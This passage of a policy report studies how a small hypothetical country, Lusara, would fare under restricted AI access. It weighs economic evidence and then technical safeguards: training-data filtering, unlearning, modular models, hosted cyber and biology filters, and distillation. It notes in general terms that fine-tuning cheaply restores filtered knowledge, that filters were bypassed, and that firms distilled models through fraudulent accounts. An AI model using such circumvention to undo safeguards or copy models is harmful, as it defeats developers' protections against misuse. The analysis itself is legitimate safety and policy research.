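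Owners of inputs have done better than most model developers so far. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, made a net profit of about $73 billion on revenue of $130 billion in the year to January 2025. Nordhaus compared profits with an innovation's value to society, not with a company's sales, so this doesn't contradict him. But profits like these suggest that a country can earn a good deal from AI without a frontier developer. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, but Lusara makes neither.

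### Adoption and national growth

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review by Wellisz (2024) for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), summarises his view that long-run growth comes from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, across many sectors. In the rival theory, nations rise by dominating a few new industries.

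In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding credits Britain's lead over France and the Netherlands during the industrial revolution to the slower spread of iron machinery through the whole economy rather than to cotton textiles, which grew fastest. His book makes similar comparisons for the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the world in chemistry but American manufacturers adopted machine tools more widely, and for the late twentieth, when Japan excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips but American firms made more use of computers.

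Unlike Lusara, these were all great powers with large industries of their own, and a small country might find it harder to adapt a foreign technology to its needs. Ding also attributes wide adoption largely to education, especially a large supply of ordinary engineers, which access to an API doesn't provide. Lusara would need programmers who could adapt a foreign model for its hospitals and tax office, although they wouldn't need to know how to train a frontier model.

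The cases also provide little evidence about what happens when a leader withholds a technology effectively. Britain tried, banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843, but foreigners hired the artisans and smuggled out machines and plans.

### Which countries use AI most

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison of AI use by country. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, using anonymised data from its own software and adjusting for each country's device use, internet access and population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the estimates for late 2025 and early 2026. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* and Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* report those for the following quarter.

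| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Norway | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
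| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The United States has most of the leading developers but ranks only 21st in AI use. None of the top five countries has a company that regularly matches the leading developers, although France's Mistral and a research institute in the UAE have released well-known models. So a country doesn't need to build frontier AI for its people to use AI widely.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, finds a similar pattern in its own records. The September 2025 edition of its Economic Index divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country that uses Claude in proportion to that population scores 1. Israel scored 7, Singapore about 4.6 and South Korea about 3.7, all above the United States at 3.6. India scored about 0.3. The index measures how much people use Claude, so a programmer who works with it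 all day counts for more than someone who tries it once. But it covers only one company's models, which are especially popular with programmers, and leaves out countries such as China where Anthropic doesn't sell them.

The heaviest users are mostly rich countries on good terms with the United States, and nobody was withholding ordinary AI services from them. Their experience is good evidence about open access to foreign AI, but weaker evidence about access on terms set by a non-proliferation regime.

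Poorer countries use AI much less than richer ones. Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* cites Microsoft figures that put AI use in the second quarter of 2026 at 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The gap has grown from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6, but the South's rate as a share of the North's has hardly changed, going from about 57% to 56%.

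Much of this gap comes from differences in internet access rather than access to models. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft put internet access at about 90% in the North and 66% in the South. If internet access in the South had matched the North's, and newly connected people had used AI at the same rate as those already online, the South's rate would have been about 21% instead of 15.4%, closing nearly half the gap. The real effect might be smaller, since people without internet access also tend to be poorer and less educated.

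AI use also depends on how well models handle the local language. Use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. Microsoft also links rising use in Japan to models' better Japanese, and Japanese developers uploaded 129% more code changes to the GitHub software platform than a year earlier, compared with 78% more worldwide. Korean and Japanese users got these improvements from a foreign company. But both languages have large, wealthy markets, and Lusara's twelve million people might wait much longer for an American company to improve its models in their language.

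### What a count of users leaves out

Microsoft's figures count someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as a company director who has reorganised a factory around AI. They also omit AI built into office software and business systems, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). This is a serious omission for Lusara, because a hospital that sent its scans to an AI model through an API might barely appear in the data.

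Some of the national figures are actually regional averages, which Microsoft uses where it has too little data. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values as a result. Coverage is also weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China. ETN reports that the count still lacks some newer services, and that including them should raise China's figure in particular.

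Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that generative AI had reached about 53% of the world's population. That is roughly three times Microsoft's estimate, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. The AI Index is also a weak check on the country rankings, because the American figures Exame reports from it, 28.3% and 24th place, are identical to Microsoft's for late 2025. The AI Index found that use closely follows income per person, though use in the UAE and Singapore is well above what their incomes would predict.

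More AI users don't necessarily mean more growth. Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026) reports that Microsoft itself warns that the share of users doesn't show how much a country gains from AI. In a Microsoft survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, organisational factors such as company culture and support from managers were more than twice as strongly associated with AI's perceived effects as workers' own attitudes and behaviour. Goron reports in *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* that 63% of workers in Ireland used AI at work, but only 40% said they had received enough training or guidance.

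Evidence from individual workplaces shows more directly that foreign AI can raise output. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an assistant built on an OpenAI model. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and less experienced agents improved most. Workers in the Philippines became more productive even though the country has no frontier AI developer. But the study doesn't show how much of the gain stayed there, since an agent can resolve more problems without earning more.

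### Models of unequal access

*The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025), an IMF working paper by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues, uses a model of the world economy to estimate how the gains from AI might differ between countries. In the model, a country's gain depends on its exposure, preparedness and access. Exposure is how much of the country's work AI can help with, so a country with many banks gains more than one with many small farms. Preparedness includes digital infrastructure, skills and regulation. Access is whether the country can get the necessary data and technology.

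Cerutti and colleagues found that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparedness and access would reduce the difference but probably not remove it, because poorer countries also have less work that AI can help with.

A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how access and preparedness can affect each other. Suppose that AI could add 5% to Lusara's output if the country were fully prepared and had full access. If it were 60% prepared and had half the access it needed, it would gain 60% of half that amount, or 1.5%. Full access would raise the gain to 3%, adding 1.5 percentage points. If Lusara were 90% prepared, the same improvement in access would add 2.25 points. A government that had invested in electricity, schools and internet connections would therefore lose more from restricted access than one that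 hadn't.

In newer simulations from the World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025*, AI raises incomes by 2040 by about 14% in high-income countries, 11% in middle-income ones and 8% in low-income ones if poorer countries do little to catch up in digital technology. If they close half the gap in digital infrastructure and adopt AI more widely, the gains rise to about 14% for middle-income countries and 15% for low-income ones. Low-income countries in these simulations nearly double their gain through better infrastructure and wider use of AI, without having to build frontier models.

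Neither the IMF's model nor the WTO's tests what happens when a supplier cuts a country off. Both rely on an assumption about how much limited access reduces productivity, because no country has been completely excluded from modern AI for long enough to measure the effect. The results are also averages for large groups of countries, so Lusara might do much better or worse than others with the same income.

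### What hosted access does not provide

An invented example shows roughly how much profit and tax Lusara would lose. Suppose its economy produces $10,000 per person, or $120 billion in total, and AI adds 5%, or $6 billion. If Lusara pays foreign providers 10% of that gain in fees, or $600 million, it keeps $5.4 billion. With a 30% profit margin, the providers would make $180 million, and Lusara would lose $36 million in tax on that profit, at a 20% rate. If its government takes a quarter of national income in tax, it would collect $1.35 billion on the $5.4 billion that Lusara keeps.

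If fees took 60% of the gain, Lusara would keep only $2.4 billion while foreign providers made more than $1 billion in profit. So the size of the loss depends mostly on price. Lusara would not earn all of that profit by building its own model, because it would first have to pay for training.

A country can sometimes attract profits without having invented anything. Ireland collected about €28 billion in corporation tax in 2024, excluding a one-off payment from Apple, and most of it came from foreign multinationals. Lusara can't count on repeating this, because Ireland succeeded partly by attracting profits that companies might have reported elsewhere. But Lusara could charge sales tax on AI services as it does on other imports. It could also tax the providers' local revenue, as France does with large digital companies, although the United States might object. Canada abandoned a similar tax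 in June 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States.

Lusara would probably miss out on few skilled jobs at frontier developers at first. These companies employ thousands of people each, whereas Microsoft put the number of software developers in the United States at about 2.2 million in 2025, up 8.5% in a year. Most technical jobs connected with AI are likely to be in firms that use it. However, Exame reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20%. Job counts also omit the start-ups that Lusara might not get if it only buys the finished service. People who leave a leading company often start others nearby, as they have in Silicon Valley for decades.

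Control over data is harder to value in money. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets courts order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's agreement. Lusara's government would have to either keep hospitals, courts and tax records off foreign services and lose the economic gains in those sectors, or accept a risk that growth figures don't measure.

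Bargaining power affects all these losses. A supplier without competitors could charge Lusara almost as much as the service was worth, which could leave Lusara hardly richer despite excellent access to AI.

A government with only hosted access also can't rely on a model for military use, because the provider can forbid that use or see what the army is asking. The financial loss looks modest, since military spending is about 2.5% of world output and even a 10% saving would be worth only 0.25% of world output. But governments don't value their armies mainly for the money they save, so a country that feared an AI-equipped neighbour might reasonably refuse hosted access however much it helped growth.

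### When AI replaces workers

Nordhaus's data come from a period when new technology mostly left people with work to do, even if they had to change jobs. If AI could do most of a worker's job, a firm would pay a provider for work it had previously paid a local employee to do. Suppose that AI takes over work for which Lusarans now earn $12 billion a year, a tenth of the country's output. The table shows how much national income would change if firms produced the same amount as before:

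| | Fees equal 10% of the old wages | Fees equal 90% of the old wages |
|---|---|---|
| All the workers find other jobs at the same pay | Up $10.8 billion (9%) | Up $1.2 billion (1%) |
| None of them find other work | Down $1.2 billion (1%) | Down $10.8 billion (9%) |

When fees are low and nobody finds new work, the country as a whole loses little, but its workers lose $12 billion. Most of that money becomes profit for Lusaran firms or savings for their customers, so the government could tax it to support the unemployed. When fees are high, most of the money leaves the country and the government can't easily tax it. This is the case in which being a user is much worse than being a producer.

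The losses would be greater for a country that exports the kind of work AI can do. Call centres and similar services account for about 8% of the Philippines' output. If American companies replaced these services with AI, Filipino workers would lose their wages and the savings would go to firms in the United States, even if the Philippines had unrestricted access to the same AI.

In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), Cristian Alonso and colleagues at the IMF modelled a rich and a poor country in which machines become better at replacing workers. Both countries can use the machines, but the rich country gains more because its wages are higher, so replacing workers saves more. Investors also move money from the poor country to the rich one, where machines earn a better return, and the poor country's output falls for a time. If the machines replace only unskilled workers,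 a country that depends on exporting what those workers make may be permanently worse off.

It is too early to say how likely this is. According to Exame, the AI Index found no large-scale job losses in overall employment data, despite the fall in employment among young software developers. But an agreement meant to last for decades would have to allow for the possibility. A promise of access at a low price would protect Lusara better than a promise of access alone. If a large part of Lusara's income moved abroad, it would also need a share of the providers' profits.

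### The cost of delay and of exclusion

Restrictions might leave a country some months behind the frontier or keep it from using advanced AI at all, and the economic difference between the two is large. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds one percentage point a year to economic growth. A country that gets every advance six months late is always missing half a year of this extra growth, so its output stays about 0.5% lower than it would be without the delay. A country excluded for five years ends up about 5% lower.

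For Lusara, with its $120 billion economy, the lag would cost about $600 million a year, while exclusion would cost almost $6 billion a year by the fifth year. The five-year totals are proportionally closer, at about $3 billion for the lag and $15 billion for exclusion, because exclusion costs little at first.

Six months is a plausible lag, since the best open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by several months. One percentage point is much less certain. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, suggested in 2023 that it might add about 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. Some people expect far more if AI automates most work. The costs increase with the rate:

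| AI adds to annual growth | Output lost by being six months behind | Output lost after five years of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | 0.035% | 0.35% |
| 1 point | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 3 points | 1.5% | 13.7% |
| 10 points | 4.7% | 37.9% |

If AI adds ten points a year, a six-month lag costs almost as much as five years of exclusion would if AI added one point a year. An agreement that states found tolerable when they signed it could therefore become much less tolerable if progress speeds up.

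The lag would matter more if progress kept accelerating, because the most recent months would bring the largest gains. If AI added one percentage point to growth in the first year and that figure doubled every year, reaching 16 points in the fifth, five years of exclusion would cost about 25% of output and a six-month lag about 7%. Exclusion would then be less than four times as costly as the lag, rather than ten times.

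When the exclusion ended, Lusara could buy the newest model at once and skip five years of older ones, much as some countries went straight to mobile phones without building many landlines. But its firms would still have to train people and reorganise their work, which countries that had used AI throughout would already have done. Some of the 5% loss would therefore probably remain for years.

The calculation may overstate the cost of a small lag. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by Microsoft's count, fewer than one in five working-age people worldwide were using generative AI by mid-2026. Most firms would not have started using a new frontier model within six months even if they could have bought it on the first day, but some would have. A Lusaran software company might lose its contracts to foreign rivals that get each new model half a year earlier, and its cost would then be much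 more than 0.5%.

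## Technical evidence: whether useful abilities can be supplied without dangerous ones

Lusara could get every new model on the day of its release and still lose part of the benefit if the supplier left out abilities it considered dangerous. The size of the loss would depend on how precisely developers can separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubted in 2024 that developers could do this, but several teams have since tried and measured the results.

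General-purpose models learn by predicting enormous quantities of text, and nothing in that process separates safe abilities from dangerous ones. Suppose a Lusaran hospital's booking system sometimes shows patients each other's records. A programmer who wants to fix it needs a model that can find the flaw, and so does a thief who wants the records. Similarly, a vaccine researcher and someone planning a biological attack would want to know some of the same things about a virus.

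A developer can leave material out of the training data, remove knowledge from the finished model, or filter what users ask and what the model answers. It can also give vetted users a version with fewer restrictions. Some of these methods stop working once the recipient has the model's weights.

### Leaving material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. They set aside any document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms. Their stronger filter discarded all of these documents, about 8% of those in the main training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In the weaker version, a small AI model checked the documents set aside from the final stage and put the harmless ones back. The checking used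 less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The team measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Many were too easy to guess (picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%), so the team kept only questions that other models couldn't answer from the choices alone. On a harder version of the test, which didn't show the choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on unrelated abilities such as reading comprehension and common sense.

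But the tests of usefulness left out virology and medical genomics, where the filter was most likely to make the model less useful, because their questions overlapped too much with the dangerous ones. An accountant in Lusara would probably never notice such a filter, but the few people there who study local viruses might find the model nearly useless.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how well filtering training data could remove medicine from a model while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology, with medicine standing in for something dangerous. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could stay in the training data without its medical passages. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one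 seven-thousandth as much computing. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer can remove one subject from a model and keep a closely related one. However, it comes from small models, and Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove because their models were too weak to show any dangerous ability worth removing.

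A less precise filter forces the developer to leave in more dangerous material or throw out more useful material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares two filters for removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. One removes only the articles classified as biology. The stricter one also removes articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, in case they contain biology too.

### How long a filter lasts

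O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge, as anyone with the weights could. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods could resist.

The filter is much less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse it would cost less than $100, assuming the person already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be the main obstacle. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and it was deliberately harmless. Hazardous text would probably be harder to assemble.

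A filter could therefore stop an amateur who downloads an open-weight model, but it would hardly delay a government with its own biologists. An NPT+ agreement has to address both threats. The great powers might accept filtered open-weight models for Lusara if they mainly feared terrorists, but a filter would do little to reassure them if they feared Lusara's army.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that it reads later, for example through a web search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of hosted models could make use of this by serving everyone the same filtered model and connecting only vetted users to a database containing the missing knowledge.

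Dangerous abilities may be easier to keep out of larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed proportionally more from larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues found that removed abilities were harder to restore in them. But the biggest models in these experiments had only a few billion parameters, and nobody has shown publicly that the trend continues in frontier models.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

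Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run, so developers would much prefer to remove dangerous knowledge afterwards, a practice called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with one unlearning method, which scrambles the model's internal processing whenever a harmful subject comes up. At first it worked about as well as the filter, but when the team trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, the protection from unlearning quickly disappeared, while the filtered models were unaffected.

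That matters to Lusara because its university would want to fine-tune an open-weight model on the national language. If unlearning were the only safeguard, the university could undo it by accident and not find out.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also found that further training mostly reversed unlearning. They proposed building the model from the start so that the dangerous part can be removed. They added four small modules to an ordinary network, one each for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Training on virology text always changed the virology module, but changed the shared part of the network only about half the time. As a result, most of what was specific to virology ended up in a module that the developer could switch off.

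A single training run with four modules can produce 16 versions of a model, because each module can be switched on or off. A developer could offer a hospital laboratory the version with the virology module and a power company the one with the nuclear module, or switch off all four before publishing the weights. Filtering the training data would require a separate run for every version, which no one could afford for a frontier model. In models with 800 million parameters, the modules separated the fields about as well as filtering did, with little loss of general ability.

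The modules worked clearly better than filtering when half of the training text had no labels, and in practice much of it would have none. With the modules switched off, the model was about as good in the removed fields as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. With filtering, it was about as good as one 85% of the way through. But a model 60% of the way through training still has considerable knowledge of those fields. The test of whether the removed knowledge would stay removed was also mild, because it used only about half a million tokens of further training, compared with 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

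### Filters on a hosted model

A provider that keeps the weights can leave the dangerous abilities in the model and filter out requests for them. The filter is usually a separate program, so a recipient who held the weights could run the model without it.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had filters covering cyber security, biology, chemistry, attempts at distillation and work on building rival frontier models. Mythos 5 had some of these filters lifted and went to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

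Fable's cyber filter uses a simple detector to monitor the model's internal activity in every conversation. The detector passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, the user usually gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, instead of a refusal.

Anthropic tested the filter on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average out of a possible 300. The company's scores show what the public lost and kept:

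| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Command-line programming tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Steps completed toward an attack (ExploitBench) | 78% | Not reported; Anthropic expects about the same as Opus 4.8 | 40% |

Fable kept nearly all of Mythos's advantage over the older model on the software repairs, but less than a third of it on the command-line tasks, because the filter sent 21% of those attempts to Opus 4.8. So the filter removed the dangerous ability, but it also considerably reduced performance on one of two kinds of programming that are ordinary work for a software company. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and benchmark tasks may set off the filter more or less often than real customers' requests do.

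Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average in real use. Some users may have been affected far more than others. At launch, Fable passed most requests about biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a drug company might have triggered the filters all day and a bank might never have. Anthropic admitted that the filters were broader than it wanted and said it had chosen to release the model sooner rather than wait for better filters.

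A biologist who gets the older model, Opus 4.8, instead of Mythos 5 loses more on some tasks than on others. Mythos 5 did modestly better on a set of hard biology problems, scoring 46% to Opus 4.8's 40%. But when Anthropic's scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had produced them, they preferred those from Mythos 5 about 80% of the time.

Users also lose some privacy. Anthropic keeps all conversations with models of this class for 30 days, including those of business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train on the conversations and to log any staff access.

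The filters are hard, but not impossible, to get past. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around them without finding one, although the British government's AI Security Institute made some progress in a short test. A reported bypass soon after the launch led to the American government order that suspended foreign access to both models. Anthropic has kept the two-tier arrangement. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again described one model with two levels of safeguards.

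### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a similar plan in September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the level of cyber ability it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity.

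The public version of GPT-6 Astra will review code for security but won't create attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to open the advanced functions to testers first, and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI wouldn't name the others. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might flag legitimate work.

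The restricted part is becoming more valuable. Android Central reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, three months after Mythos 5 scored 78%, although the two companies may have run the test differently. If that continues, the public version of each new model will fall further behind the version for vetted users, at least in cyber security.

Under a tiered release, the provider is technically able to supply Lusara with the abilities, so Lusara's access depends on the political question of who counts as a trusted user. Anthropic said that it would widen access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the American government. A Lusaran agency that protects the country's power grid has as good a reason to want the full model as an American one, but it would have to persuade a foreign company, and perhaps a foreign government, to trust it.

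### Why biology is easier to separate than cyber security

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology appears in a small share of scientific papers, and most users never need it. Maiwald and colleagues found that models trained on proteins became good at a family of viruses mostly by training on that family, not by generalising from others. This suggests that controlling a limited set of data could do much to limit dangerous abilities.

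Attacking software, by contrast, mostly takes the skills of a good programmer. One of Roland and colleagues' removable modules covered cyber security, but it learned from academic papers on the subject, and they measured how well the model predicted such papers. The model still learned from ordinary code, so their result doesn't show that developers can remove the ability to attack software. A developer that removed programming ability altogether would lose much of what customers pay for. This is probably why developers have relied on hosted filters and vetting to control their models' strongest cyber abilities.

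Withholding the ability to find software flaws also leaves the recipient less safe. Lusara would still get some of the benefit by installing updates when vetted companies repair widely used software. But those updates wouldn't fix the booking system that a local firm wrote for Lusara's hospitals. To check that system, Lusara would need somebody with access to the restricted model, or would have to rely on the weaker public version while attackers looked for a more capable one.

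Useful and dangerous abilities in biology may also become harder to separate as models improve. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. It did better than models built for working with proteins, even though Anthropic hadn't specifically trained it for the task. The company pointed out that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. If a model can work out from general knowledge what a filter removed, filtering will protect less than the experiments on small models suggest.

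### Narrow systems as a substitute

Lusara could avoid the problem for some purposes by using systems that do only one job. A program that reads breast scans can't write malicious software, even if its owner retrains it, so its supplier has little reason to withhold the weights.

Such systems can be very useful. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 29% more breast cancers than the usual two radiologists reading each scan, and they had 44% less reading to do. That is much of what a country short of radiologists wants from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found in 2019 that a better machine translation system raised exports on eBay by about 11%.

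Each of these results concerns one task, so they don't show how much of AI's total value narrow systems could provide. That depends on how the value is spread across uses. Suppose half of the $6 billion a year that AI might add to Lusara's economy came from 20 large uses and half from thousands of small ones. Lusara could pay for 20 narrow systems and gain $3 billion a year. It would lose most of the rest, because hardly any of the small uses would justify collecting the data, building a system and testing it. A general-purpose model can handle small uses, such as drafting a customs form or explaining an old spreadsheet, without anyone having planned for them.

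General-purpose models also make narrow ones more productive. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, equipped with protein-design tools, could choose where on a protein a drug should attach, select and run the tools, and recover from failures without human help. The company's protein designers say it made parts of their work about ten times faster, and 9 of the 14 proteins they tried yielded strong drug candidates. A country with only the tools would need to find experts to run them.

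A narrow system is safe only if its task is safe. Specialised biological models can help with work on hazardous viruses as well as medicines, and they are easy to modify because they are small and usually open-weight. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of several sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data, and tested how well each could predict the effects of mutations. As size increased from smallest to largest, those trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as the others on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins.

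The filter's effect again didn't last. Restoring the largest model's performance cost less than $80 in computing, and most of the necessary data was already public. The filter also removed different abilities from those a safety official would have chosen. Most of the lost ability concerned retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the mutation tests showed almost no loss for the family that includes influenza. These tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, so nobody knows how much safer the filtered models were. But Lusara's HIV researchers would have lost a useful tool, and the filter would have given its neighbours little reassurance.

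## Technical evidence: whether models and chips can be supplied for use alone

A supplier that can't remove a model's dangerous abilities can keep the weights and sell only the use of the model. It might also sell Lusara chips that are good at running models but of little help in training them. Either arrangement fails if the customer can turn use into something close to possession. Plenty of evidence now exists on models, though much of it comes from companies with an interest in the answer. The evidence on chips consists mostly of designs, a few prototypes and some instructive failures.

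### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on another model's answers to prompts. The model that gives the answers is called the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models to get smaller versions that cost less to run. A company distilling its own model can see the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word. An outside customer usually sees only the words in the teacher's answer, which contain much less information.

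*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways a teacher model can help a developer train a student model. The teacher can write new exercises and solutions, show its reasoning step by step, clean up existing training data, or grade the student's attempts. Grading is valuable because, although any computer can check a sum, only a capable model can judge whether a large program still works after someone has translated it into another programming language.

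Anyone distilling another model still needs a model of their own to start from and chips to train it on. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) explained that distillation can shorten or replace some stages of training but can't be used to steal a model wholesale. Toner heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board.

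Distillation also contributes little to reinforcement learning, one of the most important stages of training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, explains that distilled data mostly helps a student model get started, and that the largest gains come later from reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever worked. The student has to learn from its own attempts, because the teacher's attempts would show it what a different model does well.

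### The 2026 reports of large-scale distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools, while DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

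Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with an estimated 6.4 billion tokens in all the worked examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model, and concludes that even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude larger. A third would actually be 8 to 21 times as large, and the three companies didn't take equal shares. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it got between 1 and 4 billion tokens, which is fewer than in the R1 set.

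In September, America's NSA, FBI and national cyber security agency named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. In an advisory quoted by CyberScoop, they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

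China rejects the accusations, and its embassy in Washington called an earlier White House version of them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. American developers may also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

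Large-scale distillation fairly clearly happened, since three American companies and the government all describe it. How much it helped is much less clear. Toner told the Senate that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't say exactly how large they were. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports the chip controls that it says distillation undermines.

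A company might reasonably distill on this scale for only a modest improvement, though CNAS argues that doing so would be a remarkable strategic error if it didn't pay off. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a leading model's output, even 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, while a frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions. Measuring the improvement properly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, and no outsider has the data or the money to do that.

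Anthropic announced in October that it had made distillation much harder. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data distillers harvest. The new defences mainly protect the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the figure comes from Anthropic's own evaluation, and that the company doesn't know how long the defences will work against new methods.

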